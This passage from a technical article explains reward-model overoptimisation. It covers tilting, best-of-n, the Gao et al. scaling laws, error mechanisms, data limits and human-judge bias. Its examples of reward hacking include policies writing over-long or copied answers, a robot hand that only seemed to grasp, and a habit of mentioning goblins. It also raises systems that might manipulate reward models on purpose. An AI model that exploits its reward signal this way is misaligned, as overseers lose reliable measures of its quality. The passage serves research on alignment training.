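| 2 | 15% | 75% | 10% | 2.05 | 1.64 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3.6% | 48% | 48% | 2.93 | 0.99 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 12% | 88% | 3.75 | 0.24 | 5.80 |

At first, tilting mainly moves probability from A to B, which raises both averages. The true reward peaks at 1.69, when the strength is about 1.6 and the KL divergence is 0.40 nats. After that, the growing share of C lowers the true reward more than replacing A with B raises it.

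C takes over late because it starts out rare. It scores 2 points more than B, so each extra unit of strength multiplies the ratio of C to B by e², or about 7.4. The ratio starts at 1 to 399 and reaches 1 to 1 at a strength of about 3.

Best-of-n also ends up choosing C, but it does better before that because the size of C's lead doesn't affect its choice. Its average true reward reaches 1.97 at n = 11, then falls to 0.74 at n = 1,000.

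### Two averages that move differently

A small increase in the strength, λ, changes each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage:

$$\frac{d\pi_\lambda(y)}{d\lambda} = \pi_\lambda(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

Multiplying both sides by the score, or by the true reward, and adding up over all answers gives the rate at which each average changes:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathrm{Var}(r), \qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}(r, r^*)$$

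A variance can't be negative, so the average score rises as long as the policy's answers differ in score, however bad those answers are. The true reward rises only while higher scores tend to go with higher true rewards among the answers the policy currently gives. In the example, the covariance is +0.24 at the start, zero at a strength of 1.6 and −0.24 at a strength of 2. By then A is uncommon, so the covariance depends mostly on B and C, which the reward model ranks in the wrong order.

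A developer who sees only the score therefore can't tell from its rise whether the answers are getting better.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possibilities for methods such as best-of-n: the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Which one occurs depends on where the reward model's errors are.

### When a rare error stops being harmless

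Shang and colleagues prove that errors on rare answers barely affect policy-gradient training, but this guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on. C can therefore still take over in the tilted policy, which is where KL-penalised training ends up if it runs for long enough.

The policy gradient's push is also weaker for rare answers, while the factor used in tilting depends only on the score.

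Suppose training on the three answers uses exact gradients and no KL penalty, with steps of the same size as before. After 5,000 steps, the policy gives B 99.98% of the time and C less than 0.01%, less often than at the start. The average true reward is almost 2, the best possible. But C still scores 2 points above the average, so its logit keeps rising slowly. After about 10,000 steps, C's probability reaches 1%, and about 30 steps later it passes 90%. In that time, the average true reward drops from almost 2 to almost 0, while the average score nearly doubles.

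If training used sampled answers, the timing would depend on luck, because at step 5,000 the policy produces C only about once in 15,000 answers. In a real network, C could also become common much sooner if it resembled answers that training was already making more likely.

### Measuring the rise and fall

People's judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, this model labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one.

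The team used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO, and tracked the gold score of its answers. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

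Results for single questions jumped around like this, but averages over many questions followed smooth curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. A larger a makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger b makes it start falling sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be exactly right at the start, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

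The peak is where the slope of each curve is zero. For best-of-n,

$$a - 2bd = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad \text{peak gain} = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$a - b\ln d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad \text{peak gain} = b\,e^{a/b - 1}$$

(A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

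If a were 1 and b were 0.2, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. The formula predicts no gain at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large, but reaching those 25 nats would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at e times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. It can reach such distances without drawing billions of answers per prompt, so a long training run could leave the policy worse than when it started.

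### Reward-model size, policy size and the KL penalty

With larger proxy reward models, the gold score rose higher and peaked later. For best-of-n, *a* and *b* both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every model size, and only *b* fell as the reward model grew.

A modest fall in b can move the peak a long way, because b appears in an exponent. If a is 1 and b falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from 7.4 to 20 nats and the gain there rises from 1.36 to 1.79. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped (see the next section).

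The size of the policy mattered less than the team had expected. They compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion parameters. The larger policy wrote better answers to begin with and gained less from optimisation. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same, so it didn't exploit the reward model's errors any faster. With only two sizes, both small by current standards, this is weak evidence about the policies developers train today.

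Adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but didn't measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have. This can help a developer who doesn't know when to stop training. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also saw less overoptimisation with PPO's built-in limit on each update than with the explicit penalty, and couldn't explain why.

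### Random error isn't enough

People often explain overoptimisation with Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. It describes the pattern but not the mechanism behind it, and several mechanisms could produce it.

The simplest is random error. Suppose the score S is the true reward R plus an error Z, and that R and Z are independent and normally distributed. The expected true reward of an answer with score s is then

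$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\big(s - \mathbb{E}[S]\big)$$

The fraction is the covariance of R and S divided by the variance of S, which is the slope of the regression line of R on S. The covariance equals Var(R) because the error is independent of the true reward.

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is real, so choosing answers that score 4 points above average raises the true reward by 2 points. Stricter selection always raises the true reward further.

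This doesn't depend on the true reward being normally distributed. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that with independent normal error, the expected true reward rises with the score at a rate of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid S = s)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

This can't be negative, whatever distribution the true reward has. So independent normal error can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why the gold score falls.

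### Heavy-tailed error

Suppose the true reward and the error both follow a standard normal distribution, and an answer scores 10 points above average. A true reward of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as an average true reward with an error of 10, so a very high score is good evidence of a good answer. Quality can fall as the score rises if extreme errors are more common than in this case.

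Suppose the probability density of a large error falls with the cube of its size. An error of 10 is then only 8 times less likely than an error of 5, while a true reward of 5 is about 270,000 times less likely than an average one. A score of 10 therefore almost certainly comes from the error, and the answer is probably about average.

Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, then raising the minimum score for accepting an answer eventually brings the average true reward of accepted answers back to where it started. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. A moderate cutoff can still help, so the true reward may rise before it falls.

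However, heavy tails don't explain very well what Gao and colleagues saw. As an earlier section described, the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. Also, independent heavy-tailed errors only return the true reward to its starting average, while the gold reward can fall well below it, as it did for one of the Llama policies in Shang and colleagues' experiments.

The errors could still be heavy-tailed, because Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores, not the errors. They also note that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open models, or that a better search might have found extreme scores in the open models.

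### Errors that depend on the answer

Light-tailed errors can also make quality fall if they are larger for some kinds of answers than for others. Suppose half of a policy's answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are poor, with a true reward of 0. The reward model's scores are right on average for both kinds, but their standard deviation is 0.5 for good answers and 1 for poor ones.

An answer that scores 1 is good 77% of the time, one that scores 2 is good 67% of the time, and one that scores 3 is good only 6% of the time. The highest of 1,000 scores is usually around 3, so picking the top-scoring answer out of 1,000 does much worse than picking one at random. Yet the reward model scores a good answer above a poor one 81% of the time.

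Gui and colleagues prove that if a reward model's errors are normally distributed and spread most widely at one level of true reward, the true reward of the response chosen by best-of-n moves toward that level as n grows. If that level is low, best-of-n can do worse than picking at random. They confirmed this in simulations, where best-of-n failed even with a reward model that ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

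The table gives their theoretical results for different kinds of error, assuming that the true reward has an upper and a lower limit.

| Error in the score | Average true reward as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of the true reward | Keeps rising toward the best available |
| Laplace (large errors are exponentially rare), independent | Rises, then levels off |
| Student's t (large errors are much less rare), independent | Rises, then returns to its starting average |
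| Normal, most widely spread for the worst answers | Can end below its starting average |

### Answers unlike the training data

Gao and colleagues think most of the fall in quality in their experiments comes from answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data, so the reward model learns to score length highly. Optimisation then produces answers much longer than any in the data, and at that point extra length no longer helps or even does harm. The team had seen policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

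One reason the reward model's errors depend on the answer is that it is fairly accurate on familiar answers and less accurate on unfamiliar ones. Training moves the policy toward whichever unfamiliar answers the reward model scores too highly. If larger reward models generalise better, this would also explain why b falls as reward-model size increases.

An experiment by Gui and colleagues gives some direct support. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems, then used a Tulu reward model to select among them. When the reward model received both the question and the answer, correctness showed no statistically clear fall as the number of answers it chose from rose to 256. When it received only the answer, correctness peaked with 4 answers to choose from and had fallen by 6 percentage points with 256.

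The missing information doesn't seem to be the whole reason, and the unusual format of the input was probably part of the problem. When the team hid the question's content but kept its place in the conversation, the clear fall disappeared. The answers and the reward model were the same throughout, so the difference must have come from how the reward model responded to the input. On a second set of mathematics problems, removing the question caused no clear fall. Training a policy also differs from this experiment because it changes the answers rather than the input's format.

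Overall, the evidence suggests that the reward model's errors depend on the answer, and unfamiliar answers are a likely source of them. Kwa and colleagues also think this dependence explains the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues found. Nobody has yet shown how much of that fall comes from unfamiliar answers and how much comes from errors on answers like those the reward model was trained on.

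### What a gold reward model shows about people

A gold reward model can label any number of answers cheaply and consistently, so researchers can change one factor at a time, such as the size of the proxy, and measure the result precisely. The experiments show that optimisation can make answers worse even when the labels contain no random mistakes.

Gold scores can't measure how far the labels are from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold reward model trained on people's choices can also learn to reward such appearances, and its score would then count them as success.

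In the riddle example, the answer selected as the best of 30,000 said that a pothole is a structural weakness that lets water in. Its gold score of 0.55 was the highest in the series, above the 0.48 for "A sponge", though most people would probably not call it the best answer.

The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture and came from the same family of pretrained models, so they may have shared some faults. If both overrated long answers, a policy could keep raising both scores by writing longer ones, and the gold score would peak later than people's opinion of the answers. People's choices are also noisier than the gold labels, so a reward model trained on them could be worse. The curve may have the same general shape when people judge the answers, but there is no reason to expect it to peak at the same KL divergence. A later section covers experiments with human judges.

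The policies were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for more capable systems that can do so.

### The same curve without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, but answer quality can still rise and then fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

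With weaker penalties, the policies moved further from the reference policy, and beyond a certain divergence their win rates fell. Some runs did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model got worse soonest, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, like their formula for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore don't show which formula is right for these methods.

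Rafailov and colleagues argue that the comparisons don't constrain the trained policy enough. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison in which the first beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. If the reference policy gives these two answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too, whether they get 50% each or 0.5% each, with the other 99% going to the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to answers that weren't in the data.

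### Results on newer models

Recent experiments suggest that moderate best-of-n selection often does no harm. Gui and colleagues tested four reward models on two sets of mathematics problems. When the models received the question and answer in the normal way, none produced a clear fall in true reward on either set up to n = 256. The team also reanalysed public answers collected by Frick and colleagues, covering 65 combinations of task and reward model. Falls were rare and occurred only in code generation. Both analyses measured true reward by checkable correctness, so the results don't depend on a gold reward model.

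The selection was fairly weak, however, reaching only about 2.5 nats with Frick and colleagues' data and 4.5 nats in the mathematics experiments. An error can go unnoticed at that level because best-of-n depends mainly on the top 1/n of the scores. If one answer in 100,000 is bad but gets the highest score, best-of-1,000 returns a bad answer only 1% of the time, while best-of-100,000 returns one 63% of the time. A curve that is still rising at n = 256 therefore doesn't rule out a later fall. Gui and colleagues simulated one kind of heavy-tailed error that must eventually bring the true reward back to its starting average, and the true reward had not begun to fall by n = 512.

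Aouad and colleagues applied much stronger selection in their 2026 version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, then optimised against the proxies with best-of-n and exponential tilting. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any selection strength. Training the proxy on more comparisons raised this peak, with diminishing returns.

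## How much optimisation a given amount of preference data supports

A reward model trained on more comparisons can usually withstand more optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simple model of selection. In that model, the distance the policy can usefully move, measured by KL divergence, grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the gain in true reward grows with the square root of that logarithm.

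### Selecting from a stock of answers

The model has a large stock of possible answers. Each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p, so if p is 0.01, about one in a hundred answers suits that prompt.

The data are M comparisons between pairs of answers, and whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the prompt. The reference policy does not depend on the rewards either, so the average true reward of its answers is μ. The trained policy can depend on the comparisons, but it can move at most K nats from the reference policy on average. Its gain, Δ, is the average true reward of its answers minus μ.

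### The limit from divergence

In KL-penalised training, the expected score minus β times the divergence can't exceed β ln Z, where Z is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β). The same inequality holds with the true reward R in place of the score. Measuring R from its mean and writing t for 1/β gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{1}{t}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big] = \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

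The last step uses the normal distribution, for which the logarithm equals t²σ²/2. The inequality holds for every positive t, so the tightest limit comes from the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the two terms equal and gives

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

A policy can therefore gain at most 2σ with 2 nats of divergence and 4σ with 8 nats, so doubling the maximum gain takes four times the divergence. Best-of-8,192 sampling, which uses 8.01 nats, would come close to this limit if it selected on the true reward itself, gaining about 3.8σ.

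*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) had already proved this limit for any reward whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it.

For a particular set of scores, the square root is only an upper limit. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the exact gain in score from ideal KL-penalised training:

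$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r] = \beta\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)\big]$$

This follows from exponential tilting, where ln(π*/π_ref) equals r/β − ln Z. Averaging this equation under each policy and subtracting one result from the other cancels ln Z. In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, the two divergences are 0.73 and 0.57 nats. Multiplying their sum by β gives 0.65, which is the rise in average score from 1.40 to 2.05.

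### The limit from the data

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. They provide no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is μ and choosing it gains nothing on average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are allowed for the prompt, and the policy can't do better than always picking the best of these.

Let G be the amount by which that best answer exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Then exp(tG) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over the admissible compared answers. Taking averages gives

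$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tG}\big] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1 + 2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality). Taking logarithms and dividing by t therefore gives

$$\Delta \le \mathbb{E}[G] \le \frac{\ln(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is the earlier expression with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The policy has to respect both limits:

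$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The data limit is generous because its proof doesn't use the fact that comparisons show only which answer is better. The limit would hold even if the data included the exact true reward of all 2M answers.

| Comparisons | Largest useful K, p = 1 | Largest gain, p = 1 | Largest useful K, p = 0.01 | Largest gain, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.90σ | 3.0 nats | 2.47σ |
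| 10,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.45σ | 5.3 nats | 3.26σ |
| 100,000 | 12.2 nats | 4.94σ | 7.6 nats | 3.90σ |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 nats | 5.39σ | 9.9 nats | 4.45σ |

At p = 1, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the largest possible gain by only 38%.

### Choosing the divergence budget

If K is below ln(1 + 2pM), the policy may not be allowed to move far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. Raising K beyond that value can't raise the limit on the gain. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow roughly as ln(pM), so each tenfold increase in comparisons supports about 2.3 more nats of divergence. The divergence of best-of-n is close to ln n − 1, so following this rule with best-of-n means increasing n in proportion to M.

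This rule describes how the budget should grow, but doesn't give a number for any actual training run, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. Even if p were known, the theory would give only a range. To show what is achievable, Aouad and colleagues use the M comparisons to compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, which ranks the whole set. With a million comparisons and p = 1, that set has 1,414 answers. The best is about 3.3σ above average, and always choosing it takes 7.3 nats. The upper limit is 5.4σ at 14.5 nats, so the right budget could be anywhere between 7.3 and 14.5 nats.

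Random mistakes in the labels don't change the form of the result. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, each answer's share of wins still gives a good ranking once the set is large enough, because the mistakes average out.

The theory also doesn't explain why exceeding the budget does harm. If the reward model scores every answer at its expected true reward given the comparisons, the average score and the average true reward are equal in expectation, so more pressure can't raise one while lowering the other. Even a completely uninformative reward model would only reduce the gain to zero, because every answer in the stock has the same expected reward.

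Outcomes can be worse in a related model by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), described in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. A capable agent optimises a fixed, imperfect reward in a world whose present state is much better than an arbitrary one. Acting at random leaves that state mostly intact, but competently pursuing the wrong reward destroys it. They prove that, under their conditions, avoiding this requires either a limit on the agent's capability or an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. A single comparison supplies at most one bit of that information. The right limit on capability also produces valuable outcomes.

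A language model's reference policy is in a similar position, because its answers are already far better than most strings of text. Optimising a faulty score can therefore move the policy away from those answers and make it worse than it was at the start. This can't happen in the model that assumes all answers are equally promising.

### What the experiment singles out

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of M in the experiment described at the end of the previous section. The reference policy generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The team split each prompt's answers into 300 pairs and labelled them using the gold model, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons for training proxies of three sizes.

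For each setting, the team trained ten proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They fitted a + b·f(M) to the peak gold rewards, trying several functions f. With f(M) = √(ln M), R² (the share of the variation the formula accounts for) was between 0.95 and 0.99 in every setting.

For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, R² was 0.992 for √(ln M), 0.990 for ln M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. These values clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they don't distinguish between the two logarithmic formulas for this proxy. When the team added random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, ln M fitted very slightly better than √(ln M), with an R² of 0.954 compared with 0.951. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured √(ln M), though the differences were small. For example, R² for the largest proxy under exponential tilting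 was 0.970 for √(ln M) and 0.963 for ln M.

The two formulas are hard to tell apart because ln M only doubles over this range, from 6.4 to 12.6, and the square root is nearly straight there. If both curves start and end at the same points, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise.

The fits are a weaker test of the theory than an R² of 0.99 suggests. The constants a and b were free, so the fits check the shape of the curve but not the size of the gain the theory predicts. They also use the height of the peak rather than the divergence at which it occurs, so they don't directly test the rule for choosing K. The team increased M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, from two prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so the improvement may come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons.

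The cap of n = 8,192 answers per test prompt also limits optimisation, to 8.01 nats. At p = 1, the data limit passes that value at about 1,500 comparisons, after which the cap would be the tighter limit. But the measured peaks kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons, so either the effective p is small or the proxies learned much less from their comparisons than the data limit allows.

### Where real training departs from the model

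The assumption that answers are independent is the least realistic. None of the test answers came from a training prompt, so if rewards were independent, the training comparisons would contain no information about the test answers and the gain would be zero. All of the measured gain therefore came from the network's ability to generalise. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of this ability, but the model doesn't include how generalisation happens.

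A reward model trained on preferences from a narrow domain can generalise well beyond it. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from public forums. A model trained on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, reached 62.8% accuracy on general human preferences, and one trained on the same number of pairs from its mathematics board alone reached 62.9%.

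Real comparisons can therefore give information about far more than 2M answers, so the data limit may not apply to them. For instance, if the true reward depended only on an answer's length, a few comparisons could show whether longer or shorter answers were better, and only K would limit the gain. The logarithmic curve appears in this experiment and is also proved for independent answers, but that theorem doesn't fully explain the experimental result.

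Gold scores are also only approximately normal. The team plotted them for four test prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. Selection gains less when very good answers are rarer than the normal distribution implies.

Replacing the gold model with people could change the result more. The simulated noise is independent from one label to the next, so it averages out over many comparisons. But if most labelers overrate confident-sounding answers, more comparisons only teach the reward model that bias more precisely. The paper leaves tests with human preferences and with policy training to future work, along with a theory of choosing comparisons during training.

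The experiment fixed its comparisons in advance. In the selection model, choosing them along the way couldn't raise the data limit, because an answer that nobody has compared is another draw from the same distribution. A real policy, however, produces better answers as it improves, so new comparisons cover answers that the old ones didn't. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with simulated human choices. Fewer than 20,000 comparisons collected during training worked as well as 200,000 collected beforehand. Their method also chose the most informative pairs, so not all of the saving came from collecting comparisons during training. They project that a million such comparisons would match a billion fixed ones, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

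Finally, the experiment used best-of-n and tilting, without training a policy. On safety and summarisation tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the theoretical maximum gain in score at each divergence, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. A budget worked out for best-of-n therefore can't be used for a trained policy without adjustment.

### More comparisons or a larger reward model

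Other studies also find diminishing returns from data, though they mostly measure the reward model's accuracy rather than the trained policy's quality. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted accuracy on human comparisons with a formula that rises with the logarithms of dataset size and parameter count. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about 1 percentage point and doubling the parameters adds about half a point.

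*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples, and for most of them more data didn't improve performance on most tasks. This is consistent with a logarithmic law, because at p = 1, going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the data limit by only 10%, which would be easy to miss.

The content of the comparisons can matter more than their number. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, training on 800,000 pairs from Reddit gave an accuracy of only 55.1% on the same test of human preferences, compared with 62.8% for StackExchange. The team then trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs. The models became steadily better at detecting planted errors and irrelevant answers but showed no clear trend on subjective preferences, possibly because some of the subjective tests rewarded a particular style, such as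 longer answers, while the models became more neutral about style.

The evidence on reward-model size is mixed. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du et al., 2024) found that larger reward models brought only modest gains in policy training. *RM-R1* (2025) notes that in some families of reward models, versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters outperform those with 20 or 27 billion. However, its own reward models, which generate reasoning before giving a judgement, improved with size.

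*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a larger effect. Its reward models are language models that pick the better of two stories instead of scoring each one. The team used reward models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train policies by direct preference optimisation, sampling new pairs from the current policy throughout training. A 32-billion-parameter gold model then compared the resulting policies, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings.

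In a formula fitted to 16 training runs, each doubling of the reward model's size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points for reward models that answered directly and 116 for those that reasoned first. A lead of 136 points corresponds to winning about 69% of comparisons. With direct-answer reward models, the gains continued even when the reward model was larger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,488 points with a 4-billion-parameter reward model and at 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

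More training of the reward model didn't always produce a better policy. An earlier version, which agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of a fixed set of story pairs, trained a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3%. All the models came from the Qwen3 family, and the gold model was trained on Reddit votes, so these ratings may partly reflect preferences the models share.

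## What happens when people judge the trained policy

In most of the experiments described so far, another network judged the trained policy. The rise and fall in quality measured with gold reward models had already appeared in a 2020 study with human judges. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and labelers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

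Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually, the higher its prediction, the less people liked the summary. The team attributes this to the reward model's limited capacity and to its training on relatively few comparisons over a narrow range of summaries.

This test used an early version of the reward model, and the project's final policies did much better. Labelers gave the top score of 7 to 45% of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, compared with 23% of the human-written ones. When people compared two summaries from a trained policy, the final reward models still matched their choice 62% of the time. ROUGE, the older automatic measure, matched it only about half the time, no better than chance.

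### Errors in the reward model and errors in the judges

A policy can score well and still be bad because the reward model copied its judges poorly, or because the judges chose badly. If h stands for the judges' approval, measured on the same scale as the score r and the true reward r*, then

$$r - r^* = (r - h) + (h - r^*)$$

The first bracket is the reward model's error and the second is the judges' error. More comparisons from the same judges, or a larger reward model, can reduce only the first, so even a reward model that matched the judges perfectly would reproduce any bias they have.

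Training can also turn a slight bias into a strong one. Suppose hurried labelers choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits their choices perfectly scores the wrong answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. If the reference policy gives only these two answers, equally often, and β is 0.1, exponential tilting multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The trained policy then gives the wrong answer 98% of the time.

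Researchers can find out which error a policy has exploited by showing its answers to the same kind of judges whose judgements trained the reward model, under the same conditions. If those judges dislike the answers, the error is in the reward model. If they like the answers but careful judges with more time don't, the error is in the original judgements.

The labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' test disliked the summaries from the most heavily trained policies, which suggests the reward model was at fault. In the earlier OpenAI project by Ziegler and colleagues, the problem was instead that the researchers disagreed with the labelers. The labelers preferred summaries that copied text from the original, and the trained model copied heavily.

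### Length, formatting and favourite words

The two errors are easiest to separate for length. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits to improve summaries, then tested whether the reward model and a separate group of people preferred the edited versions.

| Edits | People preferred the edited version | 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| All edits | 84.1% | 82.8% |
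| Edits that shortened the summary | 76.4% | 62.6% |

For shortening edits, people's preference was about 8 points lower and the reward model's was about 20 points lower. People may have mildly preferred length, but the shortening edits may also have been less obvious improvements. The 14-point gap between people and the reward model on the same kind of edit is the reward model's own error.

The trained policies wrote longer summaries. After the team adjusted for length, people's preference for the policies' summaries over the human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 65% of the time. Some of the extra length was probably useful, because a longer summary can cover more of the post.

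The evidence on formatting is less precise. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list markdown formatting and emojis among the patterns that policies exploit. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute the appeal of formatting and an authoritative tone to people's consistent approval of these features in the training data. If so, the problem began with people's choices. Testing this would require both people and the reward model to judge pairs of answers that differ only in formatting, as in the test with edited summaries.

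The overuse of particular words has been easier to trace. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of goblins rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal meant to flag good answers accidentally favoured creature metaphors. The signal probably came from a model's judgement, because a hand-written rule would be very unlikely to reward such metaphors by accident.

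The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The habit also spread to other modes through a feedback loop in training. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company retired the personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the personality.

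This was an error in the reward signal, and people spotted its effects easily. OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool.

### Confident arguments for wrong answers

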